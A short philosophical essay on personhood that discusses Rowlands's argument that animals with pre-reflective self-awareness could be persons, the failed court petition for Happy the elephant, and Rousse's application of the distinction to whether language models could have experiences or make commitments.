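In *Are animals persons?*, Rowlands (2016) argues that many animals could be persons even if they can't think about their own minds. He starts from John Locke's definition of a person as a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. On this definition, a person needs a unified mental life. Rowlands argues that reflection can't provide this unity, though philosophers often assume it does. Suppose there are two thoughts, that the sky is blue and that it will rain later. A further thought that both are mine unites them only if it already belongs to the same mind as they do. Adding it only gives us three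 thoughts to unite instead of two, much as a second-order volition only adds another desire to a conflict of desires.

Rowlands thinks the unity comes from pre-reflective self-awareness, a way of being aware of oneself without thinking about oneself. A dog that meets another dog may find it familiar without thinking "I have seen this dog before". Rowlands counts the dog as aware of itself because, if it could think about itself, finding the other dog familiar would be enough to make it able to have that thought.

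Rowlands's argument against reflection is convincing, but his account of what dogs have is less so. It relies on what a dog would think if it had an ability it lacks, which is weak evidence of what the dog is aware of now. Rowlands also says he is discussing what a person is, not what people owe to persons. Someone who bases respect on accountability could agree that a dog has a unified mind and still deny that it has the status of a person.

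In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked a New York court to release Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo, arguing that she was a person and that the zoo was holding her unlawfully. Happy had been the first elephant to pass the mirror test, in which an animal uses its reflection to examine a mark on its own body. The petition failed by five votes to two. The majority didn't dispute that elephants are intelligent, but held that only human beings have the right to seek release from unlawful detention. Passing the mirror test is also weak evidence of self-reflection, because an elephant can recognise her own body without thinking about her own thoughts.

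Rousse applies the distinction between pre-reflective awareness and reflection to artificial systems. If a machine might have experiences, its developers would have reason to take precautions for its sake, whether or not it could reflect. The stronger demands of moral agency would apply only if it could also commit to a claim and withdraw it because someone had shown it was wrong. Rousse thinks current language models are very unlikely to have unified experience. He also says a model may change its answer merely because the conversation has changed, without giving up a commitment. A model's report that a researcher has planted a thought in its hidden states wouldn't settle whether it has experiences or can make commitments, since the report could be correct even if the model felt nothing and had no commitment to what it said.
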